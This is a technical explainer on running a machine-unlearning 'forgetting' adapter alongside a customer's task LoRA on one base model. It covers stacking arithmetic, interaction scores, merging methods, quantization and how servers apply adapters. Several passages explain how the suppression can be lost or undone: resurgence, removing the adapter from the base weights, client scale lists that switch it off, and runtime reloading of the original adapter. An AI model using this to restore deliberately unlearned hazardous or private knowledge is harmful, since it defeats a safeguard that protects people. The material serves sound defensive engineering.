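# Running a forgetting adapter and a task adapter together on one base model

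## Forgetting adapters, task adapters and the base model they share

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To change one thing about a model, developers rarely retrain all of it. They often train an adapter instead, which is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones and can be removed. A task adapter teaches the model a job, such as writing database queries. A forgetting adapter stops the model from producing chosen knowledge or content, such as a person's private details or instructions for making a pathogen. Forgetting adapters come from the field of machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data.

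Different people usually train the two adapters at different times, and neither adapter's training accounts for the other. Running both at once therefore raises the questions of when the task adapter brings the forgotten behavior back and when the forgetting adapter harms performance on the task.

### Base models, descendants and low-rank adapters

The base model is the pretrained model to which developers add adapters, and its weights stay frozen throughout. Most widely used base models have many derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights before further training, merging or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped such relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository.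 IBM's Granite 3.1, a modest example, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Here, "descendant model" has a narrower sense and means either the base plus a task adapter or the base after someone has trained its weights further. Further training replaces the original weights, which a task adapter leaves intact, so a result measured on one kind of descendant may not carry over to the other.

Nearly all the adapters at issue are low-rank adapters, usually called LoRAs after the method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. A typical weight matrix W in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it holds 16,777,216 numbers. A low-rank adapter leaves them unchanged and learns an update to W, the product BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter has 131,072 in all, 1/128 as many as W.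 The 16 is the adapter's rank, and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, recommends that value as a starting point.

For an input vector x, the layer with its adapter computes

Wx + (α/r) · B(Ax)

where r is the rank and α a constant that the developer picks. The step Ax boils 4,096 input numbers down to 16, and B turns those 16 into a correction to the layer's output. The rows of A are thus the adapter's reading directions, the features of the input it responds to, and the columns of B are its writing directions. The factor in front is the scaling coefficient, which sets how strongly the adapter acts. Training normally starts with random values in A and zeros in B, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, explain, so that a fresh adapter changes nothing.

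Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a total of about 3 million parameters for rank-1 adapters on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B. The count grows in proportion to the rank, so rank-16 adapters would have between 40 and 50 million, a little over half a percent of the model's parameters.

### Training a forgetting adapter

The developer begins with two collections of examples. The forget set holds what the model should no longer answer, and the retain set holds examples on which it should behave as before. The usual training objective adds a loss for each:

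L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The weight λ trades one against the other. Gradients flow through the whole network, but the optimizer changes only A and B.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, set out the common choices for the forget loss:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training: it lowers the log-probability of the original answers, with no floor, and can wreck the model's general ability if it runs too long.
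- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers that probability, but measures it against the model's starting point, so that the push fades as the answer becomes unlikely.
- Training on substitute answers uses the ordinary loss with new targets, either a refusal such as "I don't know" or a wrong answer.

The fading in NPO follows from its loss, −(2/β) · log σ(−β log(p/p₀)), where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability before unlearning, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss pushes log p down with a strength equal to its derivative, 2σ(β log(p/p₀)). At the start, p equals p₀ and the derivative is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With β at 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before unlearning.

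Several unlearning losses work on adapters. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) used gradient ascent to train adapters for TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it used a loss that disrupts the model's internal activations on dangerous inputs. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026) combined negative preference optimization (NPO) with a retain loss and updated only the low-rank adapter.

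The retain loss is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty on any change in the model's output probabilities there. The retain set is the weak point, because a developer can seldom collect everything the model should keep. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates it with material close to the forget set and general text such as Wikipedia articles. Such a set will include a customer's task only by chance.

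Some methods don't use a retain set. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained rank-16 adapters on substitute answers alone. For each fact to be forgotten, another language model wrote answers incompatible with it, and a filter removed hedged answers and any that accidentally repeated the truth. For example, the adapter might learn to answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France. The loss raises the probability of "Lyon", which lowers that of "Paris" because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one.

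On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world facts, with Mistral-7B as the base, the adapter stopped the model from giving the target answer on 88.5% of prompts, and on 79.4% of prompts reworded to coax the answer out. The model kept 93.7% of its performance on general tests. Fine-tuning all the weights did slightly worse, with 85.1% forgetting and 89.4% of general performance kept. Forgetting fell to 65.3% when the substitute answers were loosely related sentences ("France has many important cities") instead of direct contradictions of the fact.

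Instead of a retain loss, Liu and colleagues rely on low rank and early stopping, with a tolerance of half a percentage point on general performance. But the finished adapters lost 4 to 6% across the four benchmarks, so the safeguard is probably looser than it sounds. These results also come from one forgetting adapter running alone, so they don't show what happens when a task adapter is added.

A forgetting adapter suppresses knowledge without deleting it from the base model. Ren and colleagues separate methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress it, and they put add-on modules over frozen weights in the second group. Wang and colleagues present this as a convenience, since removing their adapter restores the original computation, but anyone who has the base weights can remove it too. Their main adapter is a full square matrix that multiplies a layer's output, though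 they also built a low-rank version. The forgetting lasts only while the adapter is running and nothing running alongside it cancels its effect.

### A provider, a customer and a deletion

Suppose a provider released a base model last year and a customer trained a task adapter on it. The provider now has to remove something from the model, perhaps after a privacy request. The customer trained the adapter before this deletion, so the training didn't take it into account.

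The provider could unlearn in the base model's own weights and publish a new base. Every customer's adapter would then sit on a model it was not trained on, and most customers would want to retrain. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page illustrates the burden. Developers who wanted to specialize the company's on-device model had to train a separate adapter, of about 160 MB, for each version of the toolkit, because each toolkit matched particular versions of the system model. (A reply in the developer-forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that support for custom adapters ends with OS 27.) Shipping a forgetting adapter spares customers this work because the base stays bit-for-bit identical and old task adapters still load.

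They may no longer work, though, and the customer may be poorly placed to notice. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a market in which people download a medical or legal adapter, trained by a stranger on data they cannot inspect, and merge it into a base they did not train. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description page is on average about twice as long as its child's, so a notice that the provider has deleted something could easily get lost.

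Few experiments test this exact case, and much of the evidence comes from similar setups. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, computed an unlearning update for a base model, fine-tuned the unlearned model, and applied the same update again. The update changed the full weights, and no adapters were involved. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a low-rank patch once per base model and added it to customers' models. But the patch restores refusals of harmful requests instead of suppressing particular knowledge, and the customers had fine-tuned all of their models' weights.

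### Four runs and the interaction

Answering the two questions requires running the base model on the same test items four times: alone, with the forgetting adapter, with the task adapter, and with both adapters. Each run yields three scores. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set questions the model still answers correctly, so a low score is the goal. Retain accuracy measures performance on material the model should have kept, and task accuracy measures performance on the customer's job.

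Studies often report only some of these runs. Li and colleagues' main comparison, for instance, is between the fine-tuned model with and without the patch. On grade-school mathematics, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 55% without the patch and 54% with it. Customers care most about this result, but it doesn't show how much the patch would have lowered the base model's score on the same problems.

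With all four runs in hand, one can ask whether the adapters merely add up. Write Y₀ for a score of the base alone, Y_F and Y_T for the score with the forgetting or the task adapter, and Y_FT for the score with both. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

I = (Y_FT − Y₀) − (Y_F − Y₀) − (Y_T − Y₀) = Y_FT − Y_F − Y_T + Y₀

The figures below are invented, purely to show the calculation.

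| Run (invented numbers, %) | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| With forgetting adapter | 15 | 68 | 38 |
| With task adapter | 78 | 69 | 75 |
| With both | 45 | 66 | 66 |
| Interaction | +32 | −1 | −7 |

The forgetting adapter alone lowers forget accuracy by 65 points and the task adapter alone lowers it by 2, so together they would lower it by 67 if their effects simply added. They actually lower it by 35. The combination has therefore undone 32 points of forgetting, an effect the literature calls resurgence. The customer's task score drops from 75 to 66 when the provider switches on the forgetting adapter. Two of those nine points match the drop that the forgetting adapter causes on the base model alone, and the other seven arise only because the two adapters run together.

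The interaction should be read alongside the raw scores. If the customer's training data contained the deleted facts, the task adapter might raise forget accuracy on its own. The formula would count that rise as a separate effect and give an interaction of zero, even though the deleted facts had come back. A floor on scores can also create a spurious positive interaction. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing scores 25%. If each adapter alone already lowers the model to that level, the sum of their effects predicts a score so far below 25% that guessing would almost never produce it, and the interaction comes out positive.

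The interaction is also noisier because it is calculated from four scores. With 400 test questions and accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the interaction has a standard error of about 5 points if the four errors are independent. Using the same questions in every run usually reduces this error, but a seven-point interaction on a test of that size would still be weak evidence, while the 32 points would not be in doubt.

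Researchers have tried four ways to keep both kinds of damage small, each reflecting a different view. The first view is that one stored adapter fits every descendant of a base model, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) applies it to refusals. The second is that the two adapters need separate directions, so *When Unlearning Fails* removes from later updates the directions that matter most for forgetting. The third is that a system should switch adapters for each input, as *MLUBench* (2026) does for a model that handles images and text and *UnHype* (2026) does for image generators. The fourth is that developers must train the forgetting again for each descendant. *MAAT* (2026) and *Unmerge* (2026) fit this view, and both work directly on the update that fine-tuning produced.

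## The arithmetic of adding two adapters

Additive stacking applies two corrections to the same frozen weight matrix. With W₀ for the frozen matrix, F for the forgetting adapter and T for the task adapter, the layer uses

W = W₀ + s_F B_F A_F + s_T B_T A_T

where s_F and s_T are the scaling coefficients. An input x produces W₀x plus one correction from each adapter, and within the layer neither correction depends on the other.

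The formula also covers customers who trained all of the model's weights. Their update is the fine-tuned matrix minus W₀, as in *Making Models Unmergeable* (2026), and it replaces s_T B_T A_T.

Both terms appear only where the two adapters modify the same matrix. Hugging Face's adapter library, PEFT, adds adapters to the query and value matrices of each attention block by default, according to its *LoRA* page. If the task adapter used this default and the provider trained the forgetting adapter only on the feed-forward layers, no matrix would receive both updates. The adapters would still affect each other, because each layer's output feeds the next layer.

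### Default scaling

PEFT computes the usual coefficient, α/r, from values stored in the adapter's configuration file. Developers can instead choose rank-stabilized LoRA, which uses α/√r and performs better at high ranks.

Suppose the provider's forgetting adapter has rank 16 and the customer's task adapter has rank 64, both with α = 16. The default rule, α/r, gives them coefficients of 1 and 0.25. The rank-stabilized rule, α/√r, would give the customer's adapter 16/8 = 2. The coefficients alone don't show which adapter is stronger, because training adjusts the sizes of B and A to the coefficient in use. It is safest to run each adapter with the coefficient it was trained with. If the customer's adapter were trained under the rank-stabilized rule but run with α/r, it would have an eighth of its intended strength.

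Merging tools usually let the user multiply this default by a weight w, so that s = w · α/r. A weight of 1 keeps the adapter at its training strength, and Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* suggests 1.0 as a starting value for one family of merging methods. By contrast, AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* describes a library that normalizes the weights by default, so two adapters with equal weights would each run at half strength.

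### Exact and inexact ways to combine the factors

A provider or customer may want to store the combination as one adapter. The exact way is to join the factors end to end, with the columns of B_T next to those of B_F and the rows of A_T below those of A_F:

[s_F B_F, s_T B_T] · [A_F ; A_T] = s_F B_F A_F + s_T B_T A_T

The semicolon means that A_F sits on top of A_T. The product equals the sum exactly, whatever the two ranks, and the joined adapter has rank r_F + r_T. Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes the result as equivalent to having both original adapters active. For two rank-16 adapters on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the joined adapter has rank 32 and contains 262,144 numbers. The coefficients multiply only one of the two factors, because applying them to both would square them. The joined adapter must then run with a coefficient of 1, which under the default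 rule means setting α to the new rank.

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) treats plain joining as a problem because the sum of N adapters disturbs the base model N times as much as their average. It therefore divides every factor by √N, which gives the exact mean of the updates. That may suit a collection of similar knowledge adapters, but the mean is unsuitable for a forgetting adapter and a task adapter because it halves both the suppression and the skill.

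Users who want a smaller file can compress the sum. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one pieces. Keeping only the r largest gives the best approximation of rank r. *Latent Merger* (2026) uses this method as a baseline for averaging adapters at a fixed rank. PEFT's merging function also uses it by default, and sets r to the larger of the input ranks.

With two rank-16 adapters, the sum can have 32 pieces, and the default drops 16 of them. All the dropped pieces could come from the forgetting adapter if the two adapters use perpendicular reading and writing directions and every piece of the task update is larger than every piece of the forgetting update. The merged file would then contain only the task adapter. Real adapters are unlikely to separate so neatly, but a weak forgetting adapter could still lose much of its effect. Hugging Face's recommendation to try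 the exact method first is good advice here.

A third method adds the two A matrices together and the two B matrices together. It keeps the rank at 16, but both adapters must have the same rank, and the result is a different update:

(B_F + B_T)(A_F + A_T) = B_F A_F + B_T A_T + B_F A_T + B_T A_F

Nobody trained the last two products, B_F A_T and B_T A_F. B_F A_T responds to inputs relevant to the customer's task and applies the forgetting adapter's suppression to them. B_T A_F responds to the inputs the forgetting adapter targets and applies the task adapter's output changes to them.

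Averaging the factors also weakens the two wanted terms. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that weighting the adapters' factors by λ and 1 − λ gives the wanted terms coefficients of λ² and (1 − λ)², and each unwanted product a coefficient of λ(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, all four coefficients are 0.25, so each adapter runs at a quarter of its strength instead of half. The "linear" option in PEFT avoids this loss by multiplying each factor by the square root of its adapter's weight, according to *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026). The wanted terms then have the right size, but the unwanted products remain.

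*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) compared merging the products BA with merging the separate factors on image classifiers, using eight task adapters and no forgetting adapter. On the smallest of three models, average accuracy was 74.1% with the products and 62.4% with the separate factors. The gap was also large on the middle model (75.9% against 66.3%) but only about four points on the largest (79.8% against 75.7%). The loss may therefore shrink with model size, though three related models are too few to establish that.

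Results look milder in an earlier paper, *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which combined language-model adapters by summing their factors. The merged adapters generally worked well, but in most of these experiments the adapters began training from the same random A. If both adapters still had the same A after training, averaging the factors would give exactly the average update, because the shared A factors out. Training does change A, but a common start probably keeps the two versions similar. With different starting values, the merged adapters did slightly worse, but their performance didn't collapse.

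A provider and a customer who train separately will almost certainly start from different values of A. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) notes that averaging can cancel parts of independently trained adapters because their orientations can differ, so it rotates them into alignment first. Summing or averaging factors is still common. It is AdapterHub's default for low-rank adapters, and *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) averages factors unless it states otherwise.

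### Subtracting an adapter

Some forgetting adapters start out as the opposite. The developer trains an adapter to produce the unwanted content and then subtracts it from the base model. Subtraction requires changing the sign of B while leaving A alone, because two minus signs cancel:

(−B)(−A) = BA

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019. They trained an adapter on highly toxic online comments, which raised the average toxicity of the model's text from the base model's 0.10 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Negating B alone lowered toxicity to 0.01. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.44 to 16.67. Negating both factors left toxicity at 0.43 because the two sign changes cancel when the factors are multiplied.

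A negative weight in a merging tool can trigger this mistake. AdapterHub's default strategy multiplies both factors by the weight, so a weight of −1 leaves the adapter's own product positive and adds the unwanted skill. A separate strategy in the library applies the minus sign only to B, but it still sums the factors of different adapters, so the unwanted products remain.

### An example in two dimensions

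A layer with two inputs and two outputs can show how the adapters can interfere with each other. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, so the base layer returns its input unchanged. The forgotten input is e₁ = (1, 0), and the forgetting update is −e₁e₁ᵀ, which removes the part of any input that lies along e₁.

The task update is b aᵀ, where a = (0.6, 0.8) is its reading direction and b is its writing direction. It multiplies b by the input's component along a and adds the result to the output. The typical task input is a itself. The table gives the layer's output for two choices of b.

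| Run | Forgotten input, b = (0.5, 0) | Task input, b = (0.5, 0) | Forgotten input, b = (0, 0.5) | Task input, b = (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| With forgetting adapter | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| With task adapter | (1.3, 0) | (1.1, 0.8) | (1, 0.3) | (0.6, 1.3) |
| With both | (0.3, 0) | (0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.3) | (0, 1.3) |
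| With both, coefficients 0.5 | (0.65, 0) | (0.55, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.15) | (0.3, 1.05) |

With b = (0.5, 0), the task adapter writes along e₁, the direction that the forgetting adapter is supposed to zero out. The forgotten input has an overlap of 0.6 with a, so the task adapter adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 along e₁, where there should be 0. The customer also gets a smaller output on the task input, (0.5, 0.8) instead of (1.1, 0.8).

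With b = (0, 0.5), nothing returns along e₁. The inner product of the two updates, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is also zero, so by that measure the adapters don't conflict. The task output still drops from (0.6, 1.3) to (0, 1.3), the same loss of 0.6 as before.

The restored signal is the product of two overlaps, (a · e₁)(b · e₁). Restoration therefore requires the task adapter to respond to the forgotten input and to write in the direction that the forgetting adapter suppressed. The damage to the task is a · e₁, the overlap between the task input and the forgetting adapter's reading direction, which does not depend on b. Separating the writing directions therefore prevents restoration but does not reduce the damage to the task, whereas separating the reading directions would solve both problems here. With a = (0, 1), the forgotten input gives 0 and the task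 input passes through undamaged.

Some methods check only one side. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* slightly changes task updates to shrink the product of one update's transpose with the other. This raised the average on its smallest image model from 74.1% to 76.9%. But that product is already zero in the example with b = (0, 0.5), where the forgetting adapter still takes 0.6 from the task.

In real layers, inputs seldom line up with an adapter's reading directions. For a task input z, the damage in one layer is s_F B_F A_F z, so it depends on how strongly A_F responds to the customer's data. For a forgotten input x, the relevant term is s_T B_T A_T x, which matters to the extent that it lies along the outputs the forgetting adapter removed. Fully determining either effect requires sample inputs as well as the two adapters' weights.

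Averaging the updates makes the forgetting worse in this example. With both coefficients at 0.5 and b = (0.5, 0), 0.65 of the forgotten signal remains, because the halved forgetting adapter leaves 0.5 and the halved task adapter adds 0.15. The task's first coordinate barely improves, rising from 0.5 to 0.55.

Summing the factors would make the result depend on an arbitrary choice of signs. The forgetting update can be written as B_F = −e₁ with A_F = e₁ᵀ, or as B_F = e₁ with A_F = −e₁ᵀ, and both give the same adapter. But with b = (0, 0.5) and full-strength factors, the first version leaves −0.6 along e₁ for the forgotten input and the second leaves +0.6, when the correct value is 0.

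The example also shows where the interaction between two adapters comes from. With b = (0.5, 0), the forgotten input's signal along e₁ is 1 for the base, 0 with the forgetting adapter, 1.3 with the task adapter and 0.3 with both. The interaction is therefore 0.3 − 0 − 1.3 + 1 = 0, as it always is in a single linear layer, because the outputs add. If the model answers correctly whenever this signal exceeds 0.2, forget accuracy is 100%, 0%, 100% and 100% in the same order, and the interaction is +100 points. A small returning signal can thus restore an answer completely if it crosses a threshold.

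### When order matters

Addition commutes, so adding the forgetting update and the task update to W₀ gives the same matrix in either order. If every layer uses such a sum, loading the forgetting adapter first or last gives the same model, apart from tiny rounding differences.

The effects of the two adapters don't add up across the whole network. The task update in a later layer acts on inputs that the forgetting update in an earlier layer has already changed, so the final output contains products of the two updates. Activation functions add further interactions. For example, suppose a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero has an input of 0.5 in the base model, and the forgetting adapter subtracts 1 from that input while the task adapter adds 1. The unit outputs 0.5 in the base model, 0 with the forgetting adapter and 1.5 with the task adapter, so the separate effects are −0.5 and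 +1. Adding both to the base output gives 1, but the unit's actual output with both adapters is 0.5.

One response is to make the network more nearly linear in its weights. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* builds on work that fine-tunes a first-order approximation of the model around its starting weights. In that approximation, the effects of several updates add. The method targets interference between task adapters. To use it here, the provider would also need customers to train their adapters this way.

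Order does matter when someone trains one adapter on top of another. Suppose the customer trains while the forgetting adapter is running and wants the output (1.1, 0.8) for the task input a. The forgetting adapter has reduced that output to (0, 0.8), so training has to supply the missing 1.1, and b becomes (1.1, 0). The task output is now correct, but the forgotten input gives 0.66 along e₁. If the provider instead trains the forgetting adapter on top of the finished task adapter with b = (0.5, 0), the forgotten signal to cancel is 1.3. The update −1.3e₁e₁ᵀ cancels it but also reduces the task output to (0.32, 0.8). In both cases, the adapter trained last meets its own goal and interferes with the other's, which can be avoided only if its training objective also protects the other adapter's goal.

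An adapter trained this way also depends on its starting point. Zhang and colleagues started with Alpaca-LoRA, an adapter that teaches the language model LLaMA to follow instructions. They continued its training on toxic replies, then subtracted 0.4 times the resulting change from the original adapter. Subtracting the whole toxic adapter would also have subtracted part of the instruction-following skill. Average toxicity on toxic instructions fell from 0.321 to 0.158, while GPT-4's helpfulness rating on ordinary instructions fell from 7.87 to 7.63 out of 10.

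DoRA, a variant of LoRA, breaks simple addition because it renormalizes the weights. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (2024) describes its two parts, a direction matrix that receives the low-rank update and a separately trained magnitude for each column:

W = m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

DoRA computes the norm and multiplies by m separately for each column. Suppose the task adapter with b = (0.5, 0) uses DoRA and the trained magnitudes stay at 1. The first column of W₀ + BA is (1.3, 0), which DoRA rescales to (1, 0). Adding the forgetting update afterwards gives (0, 0), so the forgetting works. If the update is added before normalization, the column becomes (0.3, 0) and DoRA rescales it to (1, 0), restoring the forgotten signal at full strength. An older version of Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide recommends merging DoRA adapters into the base for inference because they are slow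 to run separately. Merging before adding the forgetting adapter would also be safer, because normalization would happen before the forgetting update is added.

Multiplicative adapters raise a similar problem. One type, (IA)³, multiplies a layer's activations by a trained vector l, element by element. If an additive adapter modifies the same layer, its correction can enter before or after the multiplication, and only in the first case does l rescale it. (Subtraction also works differently here: the opposite of l is 2 − l, because a multiplier of 1 means no change.)

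The full-matrix forgetting adapter of Wang and colleagues is also multiplicative. In two dimensions, its matrix could be I − e₁e₁ᵀ, which removes everything along e₁. If it is applied after the task adapter with b = (0.5, 0), it reduces the output for the forgotten input to zero and the task output to (0, 0.8), removing everything the task adapter added. If it is applied to the base output before the task correction is added, it gives the same results as the additive version, with 0.3 of the forgotten signal remaining and a task output of (0.5, 0.8).

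A quantized model stores each weight as one of a few permitted values, so merging an adapter into it means rounding each merged weight to the nearest one. When two adapters are merged one after the other, the result can depend on their order. Suppose the permitted values are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the weight is 0.1, the task update adds 0.12 and the forgetting update subtracts 0.06. If the task adapter is merged first, the weight becomes 0.22 and rounds to 0.3, then drops to 0.24 and rounds back to 0.3. If the forgetting adapter is merged first, the weight falls to 0.04 and rounds to 0, then rises to 0.12 and rounds to 0.1. Adding both updates before rounding gives 0.16, which also rounds to 0.1.

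The order matters because the gaps between permitted values are uneven, as they also are in nf4, a common 4-bit format. On a fixed, evenly spaced grid the order makes no difference, but merging one adapter at a time can still lose small updates. With steps of 0.1, two updates of 0.04 each round to zero when merged separately, while their sum of 0.08 rounds to 0.1. Keeping the adapters separate from the quantized weights avoids both problems.

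LoftQ chooses an adapter's initial values to offset quantization error, so a task adapter trained this way includes a correction for one particular quantized base. If the adapter is used on the full-precision model, which has no quantization error, that correction introduces error.

PiSSA changes the base weights before training. It moves the largest components of W₀ into the adapter as initial factors B₀ and A₀, leaves the remainder W_res in the base, and trains only the adapter. The finished adapter BA should therefore be added to W_res, not W₀. Suppose one component has strength 5 in the original model and training raises it to 5.2. The adapter then contains the whole 5.2, and adding it to the unmodified base gives 10.2. A forgetting adapter trained on W₀ would also fail to work as intended on W_res, because the component it was meant to adjust is missing there.

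PEFT can convert such an adapter into an ordinary one by subtracting its initial values:

ΔW = BA − B₀A₀

In the example this leaves 0.2, the change that training made. The customer can add the result to the original base alongside the forgetting adapter, though storing it exactly takes up to twice the task adapter's rank. OLoRA and LoRA-GA, two other initialization methods, also alter the base weights. The conversion needs the adapter's initial factors as well as the final ones, so the customer should keep both.

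## How serving software applies two adapters to one request

The sum in the previous section assumes that both adapters run on the same input. Whether they do depends on the serving software. Developers use "multi-adapter serving" to mean either running different adapters for different requests or running several adapters on a single request. Using a forgetting adapter with a task adapter requires the second ability, which much serving software lacks.

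### Many adapters in a batch, one per request

A GPU works most efficiently on many requests at once, so servers group them into batches. Suppose twenty customers have each trained a task adapter for the same base model. As Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, explain, the server multiplies all twenty inputs by the shared weights in one operation. It then computes a separate low-rank product for each request and adds it to that request's output. For request i, the layer returns

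W₀xᵢ + sᵢBᵢAᵢxᵢ

The server needs only one copy of the base model to give every customer their own adapter. But the formula includes only one adapter per request, so even with the forgetting adapter and all twenty task adapters in memory, the server can't apply both kinds to the same request.

### What the main programs allow

vLLM, a widely used open-source server, could apply only one adapter to each prompt as of August 2026, according to its guide *LoRA Adapters*. The client chooses the adapter by sending its name in place of the model's name. Operators can also register default adapters that vLLM applies when a prompt contains a certain type of input, such as audio or an image. If a prompt matches two of these defaults, vLLM applies neither. So if a provider registered a forgetting adapter for images and someone else's speech adapter for audio, a prompt with both an image and a recording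 would run on the plain base model.

SGLang, another open-source server, pairs each input in a batch with one adapter name. Similarly, each request to Modular's MAX server names one adapter, according to the company's *Using LoRA adapters*. MAX also accepts only adapters that modify the four attention projections, so it couldn't load a forgetting adapter trained on the feed-forward layers.

llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary processors as well as GPUs, does stack adapters. In build 7965 of its server, a request can include a list with a number and a scale for each adapter, and any adapter missing from the list gets a scale of 0. Suppose the forgetting adapter is number 0 and the customer's task adapter is number 1. A client that lists only its own adapter sends

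`[{"id": 1, "scale": 1.0}]`

and switches the forgetting adapter off, probably without meaning to. To run both, it has to send

`[{"id": 0, "scale": 1.0}, {"id": 1, "scale": 1.0}]`

A request without a list uses the server's global scales, which start at 1 for every loaded adapter. That gives the right sum if the server holds only one forgetting adapter and one task adapter. With twenty customers' adapters loaded, the server would add all twenty to the same request. The operator could set the global scale to 1 for the forgetting adapter and 0 for the others, but customers would need a list to turn on their own adapters, and that list would override the global setting for the forgetting adapter too. It is safer to put a small program in front of the server to add the forgetting adapter to every list.

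Hugging Face's libraries can also stack adapters. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes two commands: `enable_adapters`, which turns on every attached adapter, and `set_adapter`, which turns on a chosen adapter and disables the rest. A developer can make a similar mistake here by loading both adapters and then selecting the task adapter, which disables the forgetting adapter.

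In PEFT, `set_adapter` can take a list of adapter names. A user in the forum thread *Correct way to load multiple LoRA adapters for inference* tried this and got an error, because PEFT allows only one active adapter at a time for layers trained in full alongside the adapter. Such a layer replaces the original instead of adding to it, so two replacements can't simply be summed. PEFT can also mix adapters within a batch, but this feature takes one adapter name per example, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* page.

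LoRAX, a server from Predibase, combines several adapters when a request arrives. According to its merging guide, it takes a weighted average of their parameters by default, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section. LoRAX also offers two other methods, TIES and DARE, but neither gives the exact sum. As Hugging Face's *Model merging* explains, DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest. TIES removes redundant entries, picks an overall sign wherever the adapters disagree, and averages only the entries with that sign. TIES is a poor fit for forgetting because the forgetting adapter could lose its entries exactly where it opposes the task adapter.

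### Fitting two adapters into one slot

If a server accepts one adapter per request, the operator can still apply both updates in two ways. The operator can concatenate the two adapters into one, which gives the exact sum of their updates, or merge the forgetting adapter into the base model and load the task adapter with each request.

Joining a rank-16 forgetting adapter to a rank-32 task adapter gives a rank-48 adapter. If the operator started vLLM with a maximum rank of 32, the joined adapter won't fit. The operator can raise the limit, but vLLM's guide advises against setting it much higher than necessary, because this wastes memory and can slow the server. Unless the operator sets SGLang's limits, SGLang infers them from the adapters it loads at startup. Adapters loaded later can't have a higher rank or modify additional layers, so a server that started with the customers' original adapters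 may need a restart before it can accept the joined ones.

vLLM also lets the operator restrict adapters to certain layers for speed. If the forgetting adapter was trained on other layers too, that part of it would presumably have no effect, and the model would forget less than the provider's tests showed.

Customers may not need to change anything when the operator installs a joined adapter, because vLLM can replace a loaded adapter while keeping its name. A client that asks for "sql-lora" would then get the joined version. The guide warns against enabling run-time loading in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. The risk here is that anyone who can load adapters could restore the original task adapter and undo the forgetting.

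With the second option, the operator loads W₀ + s_F B_F A_F as the base model, and task adapters run on top as before. Merging, joining and run-time stacking give the same weights in exact arithmetic, so they should produce the same forgetting and damage to task performance. The exceptions are the quantized models and special adapter types covered in the previous section.

### Why cached prompts depend on the adapters

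Servers avoid processing the same text twice. As a model processes a prompt, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which later tokens use to attend to that token. The server stores these vectors in the KV cache. If two requests begin with the same 8,000-token manual, the second can reuse the keys and values from the first, provided both run with the same weights.

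Adapters break that condition. For an input x, an attention layer with both adapters computes the key

k = (W_K + s_F B_F A_F + s_T B_T A_T)x

where W_K is the frozen key matrix. Changing s_F from 1 to 0 changes the key by B_F A_F x, and the value changes in the same way. An adapter that leaves the key and value matrices alone still causes a mismatch, because it alters the output of its own layer and therefore the input to every later layer.

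*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes how vLLM keeps each adapter's cache separate. vLLM divides the cache into blocks and labels each block using its tokens, the preceding block's label and the adapter's ID. The same text gets different labels under a different adapter, so the server processes it again. MAX requires operators to turn off this kind of caching when they use adapters.

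Rereading takes a lot of time and memory. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) found that reading 8,192 tokens with a rank-16 task adapter on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, took 489 milliseconds and produced a 940 MB cache. *ForkKV* (2026) found that throughput fell sharply when AI agents with different adapters worked on the same 32,000-token contexts.

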